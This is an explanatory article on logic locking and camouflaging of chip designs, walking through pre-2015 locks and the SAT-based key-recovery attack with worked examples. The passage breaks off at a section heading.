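# Logic locking, the SAT attack, and whether neural networks could be made to resist interpretation

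## What is a locked circuit, and what does its attacker have?

Logic locking protects the design of a computer chip from people who will get to see it. The designer adds inputs for a secret string of bits, the key, and builds them into the logic so that the chip computes its intended function only with the right key. The main reason to do this is that many companies send their chip designs to an outside factory, which could copy the design or make extra chips and sell them. The first significant scheme dates from 2008. In 2015, an attack using general-purpose software for solving logical formulas recovered the keys of most of the locks then available, and researchers have developed new locks and new attacks ever since.

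### From gates to a factory

The smallest working part of a digital chip is the logic gate, which takes one or more bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. NAND and NOR gates are AND and OR gates with the output flipped. Gates wired together compute a Boolean function, a rule that fixes the output bits for every combination of input bits. Chips also contain memory elements, which hold bits from one clock tick to the next. A netlist records a circuit's gates, its memory elements, and the wires between them.

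Engineers usually write a description of what the chip should do, and software turns it into a netlist. More software then places the gates and routes the wires to produce a layout, a file with the exact shapes on every layer of the chip. The factory, called a foundry, needs the layout to make the chip. Anyone with the layout can work out the transistors and, from those, the gates, so the foundry has the whole design.

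Cost drives the arrangement. *Keynote* (Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, 2019), a survey of logic locking, puts the number of design companies without a factory at about 1,350, including Qualcomm and Broadcom. There are far fewer foundries, and Taiwan's TSMC alone held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). A design house that distrusts its foundry may have few others to turn to. Split manufacturing, in which a second foundry adds the upper layers of wiring so that the untrusted one never sees all the connections, still requires that second foundry to be trusted.

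### Getting the netlist out of a finished chip

A customer who buys the chip has no layout file and must work from the chip itself. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides this work into five stages. The analyst strips off the package, usually with acid, and removes the chip's layers one by one by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. An electron microscope photographs each layer in small tiles. Software stitches the tiles together and stacks the layers, image recognition picks out the wires and transistors, and another program matches groups of transistors to known gates and traces the connections. The process generally destroys the chip, and a perfect result requires several copies.

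Even then, the analyst has only a large set of unlabelled gates. *I see an IC* (2024), a study of how people solve such problems, treats recovering the netlist and making sense of it as separate steps. The second step can require a wide range of methods.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the first step works on the newest chips. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in 2019 that shrinking transistors had not hampered reverse engineering, and they named companies that sell it as a service. Karadağ and colleagues found that published work deals mostly with manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers dealt with the generation of transistors that arrived around 2012, and none with the one that followed around 2022. Both accounts could be right, since the equipment costs millions and most practical use is in national security and supply-chain checks, where results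 need not be published. Research on locking mostly assumes the attacker has the netlist, which is accurate when the attacker is a foundry but somewhat generous when the attacker is a customer.

### A lock with one key gate

Take a circuit with three inputs and two gates that computes *y* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*. To lock it, the designer cuts the wire between the two gates and inserts an XOR gate whose other input is a key bit *k*. The locked circuit computes

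*y* = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*) OR *c*.

XOR with 0 leaves a bit unchanged, and XOR with 1 flips it. So the circuit behaves as before when *k* = 0, but the signal between the gates arrives flipped when *k* = 1.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | output with *k* = 0 (correct) | output with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
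| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong key makes four of the eight outputs wrong. In the other four rows, *c* is 1, so the OR gate outputs 1 regardless of its other input, and the flipped bit has no effect. The error rate of a circuit with a wrong key is the share of inputs for which its output is wrong, which here is one half.

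A practical lock has many key bits, perhaps a few hundred. *IP Protection and Supply Chain Security through Logic Obfuscation* (Shamsi, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the general definition. The original circuit is a function *c*ₒ of an input *i*. The locked circuit is a function *c*ₑ of the same input and a key, and there must be at least one key *k*\* for which *c*ₑ(*i*, *k*\*) = *c*ₒ(*i*) on every input *i*. There may be several such keys. For example, if the designer carelessly put two XOR key gates in a row on the same wire, the keys 00 and 11 would both work, because two flips cancel out. With *l* key bits there are 2^*l* possible keys, and each one makes the locked circuit compute a particular function. The attacker can see the whole family of functions but doesn't know which one is the original. Older papers call the technique "logic encryption", which is slightly misleading because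 the netlist stays in plain view and only the values of the key bits are hidden.

The foundry manufactures the chips without the key. The designer, or someone the designer trusts, later loads the key into tamper-resistant memory on each chip. A foundry that makes extra chips therefore cannot sell them unless it finds the key, according to *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026). All chips of one design share the same lock and key, so a single leak would unlock them all. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to deliver the key to each chip in an encrypted form that only that chip can decode.

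### Camouflaged gates

Camouflaging hides what some of a circuit's gates do. The designer builds them from cells that look the same under a microscope whether they work as, say, NAND or NOR gates. The difference may lie in the doping of the silicon, or in dummy contacts that appear to join two layers but do not. An analyst who takes the chip apart gets a netlist in which the types of some gates are unknown.

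Suppose the AND gate in the example is a camouflaged cell that could be either AND or NAND. The attacker can model it as both gates feeding a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals according to a control bit *k*. If *k* = 0 selects AND and *k* = 1 selects NAND, the switch outputs (*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*, because NAND is AND with the output flipped. This is the locked circuit above. The bit *k* represents what the attacker does not know about the cell and does not exist on the chip. A cell with four possible types would need two such bits. Shamsi and colleagues note that the number of key bits needed to describe a camouflaged circuit never grows faster than a polynomial, so the same algorithms can attack both locking and camouflaging.

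Camouflaging and locking guard against different parties. A foundry has to know which gates it is building, so camouflaging hides nothing from it and protects only against customers. According to Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison, locking can protect against all five kinds of untrusted party they list: suppliers of ready-made design blocks, companies that assemble the blocks into a system, foundries, test facilities and end users. This breadth explains much of the interest in locking, but it is a goal, and a particular lock may be too weak to meet it.

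### What the attacker can reach

Shamsi and colleagues sort attackers first by access. An oracle-less attacker has only the locked netlist. A foundry making the first batch of a chip is one example, since no unlocked copy exists yet. An oracle-guided attacker also has a working, unlocked chip, called the oracle, and can feed it inputs and record the correct outputs without seeing inside. Most customers are in this group, because anyone who can buy one chip to take apart can buy another to query. A foundry can join them by waiting until the product is on sale. Test data can give a foundry or test facility a weaker form of oracle access, since it lists the correct outputs for a small set of inputs.

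Each answer may rule out some keys. In the example, a working chip outputs 1 when *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, which eliminates *k* = 1. An input with *c* = 1 eliminates nothing. Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, counted exactly how many keys remain after a set of queries for 70 locked circuits from a public benchmark collection. In all 70, the remaining uncertainty in bits was less than the advertised key length. The count measures how much the answers reveal about the key, but not how much computation it takes to find a key from them.

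Researchers usually define oracle-guided access to include the chip's scan chain as well as its ordinary inputs and outputs. The scan chain links the chip's memory elements so that a tester can load any internal state and read out the next one. Designers add it because the factory has to check each chip for defects, and a fault deep inside might take thousands of clock ticks to show at the outer pins. An attacker who can use the scan chain sets the memory, lets the clock tick once and reads the result, so the chip behaves like a set of memoryless functions that can be queried on any input. In the lecture slides *Reverse Engineering, Overbuilding, and Logic Locking*, Pearce (2026) notes that one can extract a circuit's complete truth table this way and that the table is enough to duplicate the circuit. This is practical only for small blocks. The table for a block with 64 inputs has 2^64 rows,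 and reading them at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

When an attacker can't directly access part of the internal state, they have to steer the chip from state to state through its normal inputs, possibly without knowing which state it starts in. Shamsi and colleagues put this attacker in a separate category, the sequential oracle-guided attacker.

The most powerful attacker can read internal wires while the chip runs, and can learn a key bit by probing the right wire. Shamsi and colleagues consider protection against such an attacker extremely difficult, if not impossible. They also report that reading voltages through the back of a chip works increasingly well, even on small transistors. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that locking research assumes this attacker will be stopped by shields and by memories that erase the key when they detect tampering.

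The attack is also far harder if the attacker can't tell which parts of the circuit are uncertain. An attacker who can easily spot the key inputs only has to find their values. But if any wire might carry a key bit, or any cell might be camouflaged, the attacker has to treat the whole netlist as uncertain.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers need a circuit that matches the original on every input. Others need only an approximation that matches it on all but a small share ε of inputs. How much these goals differ depends on how often wrong keys cause errors. If a wrong key makes a 64-input circuit give the wrong output on just one of its 2^64 possible inputs, an attacker with that key doesn't have the exact function, but could probably sell the chips for years before a customer noticed. A lock whose wrong keys all have tiny error rates therefore offers little protection against this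 kind of piracy.

A third goal in Shamsi and colleagues' scheme is to identify what the circuit's parts do, such as by finding the multiplier, the register that holds the current instruction, or the border between two modules. In 2019 they wrote that the field had no formal definition of this goal. Nobody could say how hard it is to recognise a locked multiplier as a multiplier without unlocking it first, partly because the task is already difficult on circuits with no lock.

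Shamsi and colleagues explain why "making a locked chip work" should not head the list. A designer could put a small circuit on each chip that compares the key entered with a secret unique to that chip, and cuts the power if they differ. Nobody could then switch the chip on without the key, but anyone with the netlist could read the entire design and build it without the comparison circuit. Hiding the function makes unauthorised activation hard, but making activation hard does not hide the function. Recovering the key is one way to recover the function, but an attacker may not need it, because any circuit that computes the hidden function will do.

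### Satisfiability and its solvers

The attack of 2015 relied on programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. The problem is to decide whether one can set the variables of a logical formula to 0 or 1 so that the whole formula comes out as 1. Solvers normally take formulas in conjunctive normal form, which is a series of clauses joined by AND, where each clause consists of variables or negated variables joined by OR. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give this example:

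(*x*₁ OR *x*₂ OR *x*₃) AND (NOT *x*₁ OR NOT *x*₂ OR NOT *x*₃) AND (NOT *x*₁ OR *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ OR *x*₃).

Setting *x*₁ and *x*₂ to 1 and *x*₃ to 0 satisfies all four clauses.

A method called the Tseitin transformation puts any circuit into this form. Each wire gets a variable, and each gate gets a few clauses that all hold exactly when its output is correct for its inputs. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *g*, the clauses are (NOT *g* OR *a*), (NOT *g* OR *b*) and (*g* OR NOT *a* OR NOT *b*). The three gates in the locked example produce ten clauses over seven variables. The formula grows with the number of gates, whereas a truth table doubles in size with every added input.

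Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every SAT formula would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers widely conjecture that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver tries a value for one variable and then works out what that choice forces. If all but one of the terms in a clause are 0, the last one has to be 1. This rule often sets many variables. In the locked example with *a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *y* = 1, as observed on a working chip, the AND gate's clauses force *g* = 1, the OR gate's clauses force the XOR gate's output to be 1, and the XOR gate's clauses then force *k* = 0, so the solver doesn't have to guess. When the forced values contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction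 to the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It then undoes choices, often several at once. If a contradiction remains when there are no choices left to undo, the formula has no solution.

Solvers of this kind routinely handle formulas from hardware verification with millions of variables. According to *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026), there is still no rigorous account of which practical formulas are easy for them, or why. Researchers have constructed small families of formulas that provably defeat the method. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track at the field's annual competition that year solved 327 of 400 problems within 5,000 seconds each. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a research group's conference report, gives 276 for the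 2026 winner, but the problems change from year to year, so the two counts are not comparable.

The attacker's main tool, the SAT solver, keeps improving through the work of people who have no interest in locks. Fichte and colleagues describe a contest between 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers, which showed that better algorithms had contributed more than better hardware. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had AI coding agents rewrite solvers from the 2024 SAT competition. The best rewritten solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same hardware.

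A trained neural network raises a similar problem. Anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it and inspect every step of the calculation, much as an attacker can read a netlist. Could its developer lock it with a key, or make it hard to explain even when every weight is visible, any more successfully than chip designers have hidden their circuits?

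## Why did designers before 2015 believe that their locks were secure?

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published the first significant lock in 2008 and named it EPIC, for "Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits". EPIC puts key gates on randomly chosen wires, avoiding those where an extra delay would slow the whole chip. Some key gates are XOR gates and others are XNOR gates, which are XOR gates with the output flipped. On its own, an XOR gate needs a key bit of 0 and an XNOR gate needs a 1, so anyone could read the key off the gate types. To prevent this, the designer pairs some key gates with an inverter, which reverses the key bit they need, and lets the design software merge the inverter into neighbouring gates. An attacker who finds an XOR gate then can't tell whether a nearby inverter belongs to the lock or to the original circuit.

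EPIC delivers the key encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key cipher, and random variations in manufacturing make each chip respond differently. Plaza and Markov write in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking* that EPIC was intended to make tampering unprofitable and attacks computationally infeasible. It was not meant to stop an attacker with unlimited resources.

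### The cost of guessing

A 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. A million machines, each working at that rate, would finish in about five hours, so a 64-bit key offers little protection against an opponent who can afford them. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and with 128 bits the same machines would need about 10^16 years.

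The arithmetic correctly shows how much work guessing takes, but guessing is the best attack only if a failed guess reveals nothing except that the key is wrong. Cipher designers work hard to get this property by making a change to one key bit scramble the whole output. There is no particular reason to expect it in an ordinary circuit with a few XOR gates added.

EPIC's inventors also had an argument from complexity theory. As Shamsi and colleagues describe it, finding the key means solving a quantified Boolean formula, one that contains "there exists" and "for all":

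there exists a key *k* such that, for all inputs *i*, *c*ₑ(*i*, *k*) = *c*ₒ(*i*).

A SAT problem has only a "there exists" quantifier, and a proposed solution is quick to check. Finding the key to a locked circuit adds a "for all" quantifier, because the key must make the circuit correct on every input. Checking even one proposed key can therefore be as hard as SAT itself. Problems that alternate the two quantifiers are widely believed to be harder than SAT, and EPIC argued that this one becomes intractable as the key grows.

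This argument has two gaps. As with SAT, the formulas from real circuits may be much easier than the worst case. Also, an attacker with a working chip doesn't have to solve the formula as written. The SAT attack later avoided the "for all inputs" condition by querying the chip on a small number of well-chosen inputs.

Others doubted EPIC's assumptions about the attacker. Koontz (2008), in *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, a mailing-list post from the month EPIC made the news, remarked that the scheme seemed to assume a pirate outside the design tools, the factory and the test facility. That assumption is awkward because the lock was meant to stop piracy by factories. Plaza and Markov later noted that a locked chip fails its factory tests, so under EPIC someone has to unlock it at the factory first, which gives the factory working chips to study.

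### Reading the key one bit at a time

The first sophisticated attack adapted a method engineers use to find manufacturing defects. To check whether a wire deep inside a chip is stuck at 0 or 1, they look for an input that would make the fault visible at an output. In *Security analysis of logic obfuscation*, Rajendran, Pino and colleagues (2012) used this method to read EPIC's key bits.

To find *k* in the locked circuit from before, *y* = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*) OR *c*, the attacker first "justifies" the signal that enters the key gate, which means choosing inputs that give it a known value. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 makes it 1. Next the attacker "sensitises" a path from the key gate to the output, so that any change at the gate changes the output. The OR gate passes the signal only if *c* = 0. With these inputs, the output is 1 XOR *k*. A working chip outputs 1 for the same inputs, so *k*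 = 0.

If there are more key gates, the attacker also has to keep the other unknown bits from disturbing the reading. Suppose the circuit is

*y* = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) OR (*d* AND (*c* XOR *k*₂)).

The attacker can set *d* = 0, so that *k*₂ doesn't affect the output, and read *k*₁ as before. Knowing *k*₁, the attacker can then choose *a* and *b* to make the left half 0, set *d* = 1, and read *k*₂.

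Rajendran and colleagues found that this attack takes time proportional to the number of key bits. Doubling the key length therefore doubles the work, whereas it squares the number of guesses in a brute-force search. The attack requires a working chip whose internal registers the attacker can set and read. Shamsi and colleagues credit it with starting the field's discussion of what researchers should assume an attacker has.

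### Key gates that interfere

Rajendran and colleagues also proposed a fix. Remove the input *d* from the last example:

*y* = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) OR (*c* XOR *k*₂).

The attacker can read *k*₁ only by holding *c* XOR *k*₂ at 0, which requires knowing *k*₂, and reading *k*₂ requires knowing *k*₁. The two key gates interfere, so the attacker can't read either bit alone. The designer can draw a graph with a dot for each key gate and a line between any two that interfere, and choose positions that produce as many lines as possible. The ideal is a clique, a group in which every pair is joined. This method became known as strong logic locking.

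An attacker can still find both bits by testing them together. The output is 0 for only one of the four combinations of (*a* AND *b*) and *c*, the one that matches *k*₁ and *k*₂. Three queries are always enough, because if all three return 1, the remaining combination is the key. If *m* key gates fed one OR gate like this, the attacker might need 2^*m* − 1 queries, and designers were relying on this kind of exponential growth.

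But interference only prevents the attacker from reading key bits separately. An output that depends on several unknown bits can still rule out many combinations of them. In the example, a working chip outputs 0 when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, and that output alone determines both bits. The number of combinations that a typical output rules out depends on the circuit, and the argument from interference does not establish a limit on it.

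### Sixty-three camouflaged gates

The same attack and the same fix apply to camouflaged gates. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques*, a page from Sinanoglu's laboratory, gives an example with two cells that could each be NAND or NOR. The two types give the same output as each other when their two inputs are equal, so the attacker has to feed each cell one 0 and one 1, which makes a NAND output 1 and a NOR output 0. A single input pattern does this for both cells and carries both results to the circuit's outputs. The laboratory's countermeasure is to camouflage a clique of gates that interfere with one another.

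In 2013 Rajendran, Sam, Sinanoglu and Karri used this method to choose 63 gates to camouflage in a benchmark circuit of just over 2,400, or 2.6% of the total. They claimed that even an attacker who could test a billion input patterns a second would need several thousand years to identify the gates. According to *Is the Secure IC camouflaging really secure?*, they argued that the attacker has to search by brute force through every way of assigning XOR, NAND or NOR to the camouflaged gates. For 63 gates, that is 3^63, or about 10^30, combinations. If that premise was right, trying them all at a billion a second would take some 36 trillion years, far longer than they claimed.

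Designers assumed that interference between gates left attackers no alternative to brute force. According to *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015), the earlier result appeared to establish that the attacker's time grows exponentially with the number of camouflaged gates, but the paper's own attack took minutes.

### Making wrong keys do more damage

Designers also worried that a chip with the wrong key might still give the right output too often. Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran give an example in *Logic Encryption* (2014), their final report on a project for the US Air Force. They added one XOR key gate to C17, a tiny benchmark circuit with five inputs. The wrong key gave a wrong output for only 12 of the 32 possible inputs. A pirate might still be able to use such a chip, for instance by writing software that avoids the few instructions a processor gets wrong.

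Their remedy, fault-based locking, also borrows from testing. A wrong key bit at an XOR key gate flips the value on a wire, much as a defect would, so software for simulating defects can show where a flip would most affect the circuit's outputs. For each wire, the designer simulates 1,000 random inputs and counts how many would produce a wrong output if the wire were stuck at 0, and how many output bits would be wrong in total. The designer multiplies the two counts, does the same for stuck at 1, and adds the two products. The designer puts the next key gate on the wire with the highest score, then repeats the process with random wrong values on the key gates already placed, because several flips can cancel one another out.

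Designers wanted a wrong key to corrupt half of the output bits. An attacker who wants to repair the output has to work out which bits to flip, and the number of possible choices is largest when half of them are wrong. If every bit were wrong, the attacker could just flip them all. On the benchmark circuit C7552, fault-based placement reached the 50% target with 55 XOR or XNOR key gates, while random placement reached only 20% with 126.

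This is useful against a pirate who hopes a wrong key will work well enough. But as a measure of how hard the lock is to break, it assumes that the attacker has no correct outputs to compare with. Someone with a working chip can see which bits are wrong, and can easily recognise and discard a wrong key that corrupts half of them.

### Climbing towards the key

In 2014 Plaza and Markov showed that an attacker can also tell how close a wrong key is to the right one. Markov was one of EPIC's inventors. The attacker needs a set of test inputs with the correct responses, or a working chip that produces those responses. The attacker also needs either the netlist, to simulate the locked circuit, or a physical chip whose key inputs they can control.

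The attacker starts with a random key, runs the tests, and counts how many output bits are wrong. Then the attacker flips one key bit, runs the tests again, and keeps whichever value gives fewer errors. The attacker does this for every key bit in random order, perhaps several times, until the key passes every test. If the attacker gets stuck before then, they start again from a new random key. This method is called hill climbing. If each key gate affected a different output, each corrected bit would remove some errors, so the attacker could find the key one bit at a time. Real key gates overlap more than this, but the correct value of a bit still gives fewer errors often enough for the method to work.

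Plaza and Markov locked ten benchmark circuits with randomly placed XOR gates and attacked each one four times. With 32 key bits, every attack succeeded, typically after trying about 1,000 of more than four billion possible keys. With 64 bits, the attack succeeded every time on seven circuits and three times out of four on two more. The average number of keys tried ranged from about 1,300 to 38,000, out of 1.8 × 10^19 possible keys. With 128 bits, the attack unlocked only four of the ten circuits at least once within a limit of a million keys or two hours.

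Interference seems to have helped the defender here. The only circuit that withstood every attack at 64 bits was the smallest, which had 383 gates, so few that 64 key gates were bound to interfere with each other. The attack succeeded in all four runs on the largest circuit, which had 26,717 gates. But the attack was simple, and Plaza and Markov expected that a more sophisticated search might separate the interfering bits. In more than half of the circuits, the attack also found keys that passed every test without unlocking the circuit, so the attacker has to check a promising key on further inputs.

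Plaza and Markov did not conclude that EPIC was defeated, since its encryption still prevents anyone from directly entering a key they have found. To use the key, a factory would have to make a small change to the chip's masks, the templates used to print it. They proposed a different lock, which uses a multiplexer to choose between a correct signal and a decoy that agrees with it on every factory test but differs on other inputs. For example, a signal *x* can have the decoy *x* AND *z*, where *z* is 1 in every test that makes *x* equal to 1. All keys then pass the tests equally well, so the test results don't help an attacker improve a guessed key step by step, and the factory can test the chips before anyone unlocks them. Plaza and Markov acknowledged that an attacker could still compare outputs with an unlocked chip on other inputs, and that their lock only makes this attack harder.

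### An answer to each known attack

The Air Force report's security analysis, written by three of the four researchers behind the 2012 attack on EPIC, shows how designers reasoned at the time about four attacks. Against brute force, the designer can use a longer key. An attacker who tries to correct the wrong output bits faces too many combinations. One who tries to remove the key gates can't tell which inverters belong to the lock. And one who buys a working chip can't reach its internal registers, because the designer disables the scan port after testing. This last defense protects the lock only while the port remains disabled.

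The Air Force Research Laboratory report acknowledges that a formal proof could ensure that an attacker needs brute force, but each design would need its own proof, which might not be practical. The other schemes also lacked such a proof. The argument for EPIC ruled out guessing and directly solving the quantified formula, the one for strong locking ruled out reading the key bits one by one, and the one for the multiplexer lock ruled out hill climbing on the factory's tests. These arguments did not cover attacks that had yet to be invented. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019) later described random, fault-based and strong locking as protecting against "brute-force and other simple attacks", a modest claim given that one of them had helped design two of the three schemes.

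## How does the SAT attack find the key?

Two research groups published the SAT attack in 2015. In February, El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara used it on camouflaged gates in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging*. In May, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik used it on logic locking in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*. Earlier attackers had tried to isolate one key bit at a time or to improve a guessed key. In the SAT attack, the attacker uses a solver to find an input for which two possible keys produce different outputs, then uses the working chip's output to reject at least one of those keys.

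### Finding inputs that separate keys

*Logic Locking*, a set of tutorial slides by Guin and Subramanyan (2019), starts with a simpler attack that almost works. The attacker feeds random inputs to a working chip, records the outputs, and has a SAT solver find a key that fits all of them. But every key may give the same output on many of these inputs, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker also can't tell when to stop, because a key that fits the first thousand outputs may fail on the next one.

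The SAT attack solves both problems with a miter, a circuit made of two copies of the locked circuit that share their inputs but have separate keys, *k* and *k*′. An XOR gate compares each output of one copy with the same output of the other, and an OR gate combines the comparisons. The miter outputs 1 exactly when the copies differ in at least one output bit.

The attack goes as follows, with *c*ₑ as the locked circuit and *c*ₒ as the original function:

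1. Build the miter and turn it into clauses with the Tseitin transformation.
2. Have the solver look for an input *i* and two keys *k* and *k*′ that make the miter output 1. The input it finds is called a distinguishing input.
3. Apply this input to the working chip and record the output, *y* = *c*ₒ(*i*).
4. Add two constraints to the formula, *c*ₑ(*i*, *k*) = *y* and *c*ₑ(*i*, *k*′) = *y*, with *i* and *y* fixed at the values just observed.
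5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solver shows that the miter has no solution.
6. Remove the miter, keep the constraints, and solve for any key that satisfies them.

The two keys the solver finds in step 2 serve only to produce a useful input. The constraint in step 4 has to apply to both keys. Otherwise, the solver could keep pairing a good key with one that the chip's outputs have already ruled out. In practice, each constraint is another copy of the locked circuit with its inputs and outputs fixed and only the key bits left open. An attacker who knows something else about the key can add that as a constraint too. *Modeling Techniques for Logic Locking* (2020) gives timing limits as an example.

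### A worked example

Take the circuit with two interfering key gates from before:

*y* = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) OR (*c* XOR *k*₂).

The original function is (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*, so the correct key is *k*₁*k*₂ = 00. The table shows the output under each key. Inputs with the same *c* and the same value of *a* AND *b* give the same output, so four rows cover all eight inputs.

| *a* AND *b* | *c* | working chip | key 00 | key 01 | key 10 | key 11 | keys eliminated |
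|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 01, 10, 11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Suppose the solver first finds *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, with 00 and 10 as the two keys that disagree. The chip outputs 0. With these values filled in, the constraint becomes *k*₁ OR *k*₂ = 0, which forces both key bits to 0. When the solver runs again, both copies of the circuit must have the key 00, so they can't disagree and the miter has no solution. The last step returns 00, after a single query.

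The solver might instead start with *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. The chip outputs 1, and the constraint is (NOT *k*₁) OR *k*₂, which eliminates only the key 10. The next distinguishing input might have *a* = *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, which eliminates 01, and the one after that *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, which eliminates 11. This three-query run is the longest possible. If the solver finds an input from the first row at any point, the attack ends immediately.

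The attacker can't know in advance that the first row is the best. In every row, one of the four keys outputs 0 and the other three output 1. The first row eliminates three keys only because the correct key is the one that outputs 0 there.

### Why the loop ends with a correct key

Every query eliminates at least one remaining key. The solver finds two keys that fit all the earlier answers but give different outputs on the new input, and the chip's output can match at most one of them. With *l* key bits, the loop therefore ends after at most 2^*l* − 1 queries. It never repeats an input, because all the keys that survive a query give the same output on that input.

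The attack never eliminates the correct key, because that key gives the same output as the chip on every input. When the miter has no solution left, all the remaining keys agree on every input, including those the attacker never tried. They therefore all produce the same function as the correct key, so the attacker can use whichever one the solver returns, even if it differs from the designer's.

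This also deals with the "for all inputs" condition that EPIC relied on. The attacker doesn't check a proposed key on every input, because the solver's failure to find a disagreement proves that no further check is necessary.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the attacker's netlist is accurate and that the output depends only on the input and the key. *CycSAT*, by Zhou, Jiang and Kong, shows that a lock can break the second assumption by adding feedback loops. A loop can sometimes hold either a 0 or a 1 under the same input and key, so the solver may report the same distinguishing input forever. For locks with at least one correct key that opens every loop, the paper restores the attack by adding a constraint that rules out keys that leave a loop closed.

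The attack also requires the chip to give the same answer to the same input every time. *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Ahmed and Shamsi, 2026) examines chips with hidden random inputs, such as those whose locks deliberately add noise to the scan chain's output. A single answer from such a chip no longer proves a key wrong, so the attacker needs statistics. If each output bit flips with a probability of exactly one half, the answers contain no information. Ahmed and Shamsi replaced the SAT solver with one that handles probabilities, but their direct version of the attack scaled poorly beyond a few tens of gates.

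The basic attack needs a scan chain. El Massad and colleagues sketch an alternative for chips where the scan chain misses some memory elements but the attacker can reset them to a known state. The attacker finds distinguishing inputs for one clock tick, then joins two copies of the circuit to represent two ticks, then three, and so on, up to the maximum number of ticks needed to get from any state to any other. They left testing this for later work.

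### How much each answer rules out

The loop is guaranteed to end within 2^*l* − 1 queries, but that bound is no better than brute force. The attack is dangerous because it usually ends much sooner. Zhou and colleagues write that it was surprising how many wrong keys a single distinguishing input can exclude.

In the worked example, the query *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 produced two clauses with one key bit each, NOT *k*₁ and NOT *k*₂, and the query *a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0 produced one clause with two key bits. A clause on *m* key bits excludes one in 2^*m* of all keys, so a one-bit clause excludes half of them and a two-bit clause excludes a quarter. With a 128-bit key, a one-bit clause removes 2^127 keys. Each new answer adds more clauses, and the solver combines them with the old ones. For instance, once *k*₁ is fixed at 0, the clause *k*₁ OR NOT *k*₂ forces *k*₂ to be 0.

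Real circuits often produce short clauses because their key gates are scattered, and with the inputs fixed, many can't affect a given output. Each query to a circuit with a hundred outputs also provides a hundred constraints. Interference between key gates only makes the clauses longer.

The error rate gives another way to see it. Suppose every wrong key gives a wrong output on at least a share *e* of inputs. A wrong key survives a random query with a probability of at most 1 − *e*. After *q* random queries, the expected number of wrong keys left is at most

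2^*l* × (1 − *e*)^*q*.

For a 128-bit key and an error rate of one half, 140 random queries bring this below 1 in 4,000. An error rate of one tenth requires about 920 queries. But if each wrong key fails on only one of 2^64 inputs, the formula gives more than 10^21 queries. Fault-based locking, which raises the error rate, therefore makes each answer more informative. Most real locks have some wrong keys that rarely cause errors. The solver helps a great deal with these keys because it can directly find inputs that expose them, which random testing would almost never hit.

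In 2026 Thornton measured this on a common scale by treating the surviving keys as a "version space", a machine learning theory term for all the hypotheses that still fit the evidence. If all keys are equally likely at the start, the attacker's remaining uncertainty in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of survivors. The worked example starts with four keys, or 2 bits. The query *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 leaves one key and so supplies both bits, while *a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0 leaves three keys and supplies only about 0.4 bits. Before seeing the answer, the attacker would expect about 0.8 bits from either query.

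An attacker who wants to use as few queries as possible can choose the input expected to be most informative each time. The ordinary SAT attack instead accepts any distinguishing input. Choosing the best one requires counting the surviving keys, which is generally harder than finding one of them. Thornton's method counts them exactly by passing partial counts between neighbouring gates in the netlist. The same approach can be used to work out how strongly a match between a few numerical summaries of two circuits suggests that the circuits are the same. The unknown is then a whole Boolean function rather than a key. In both problems, an analyst who treats the observations as independent will be too confident.

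### Thousands of years become minutes

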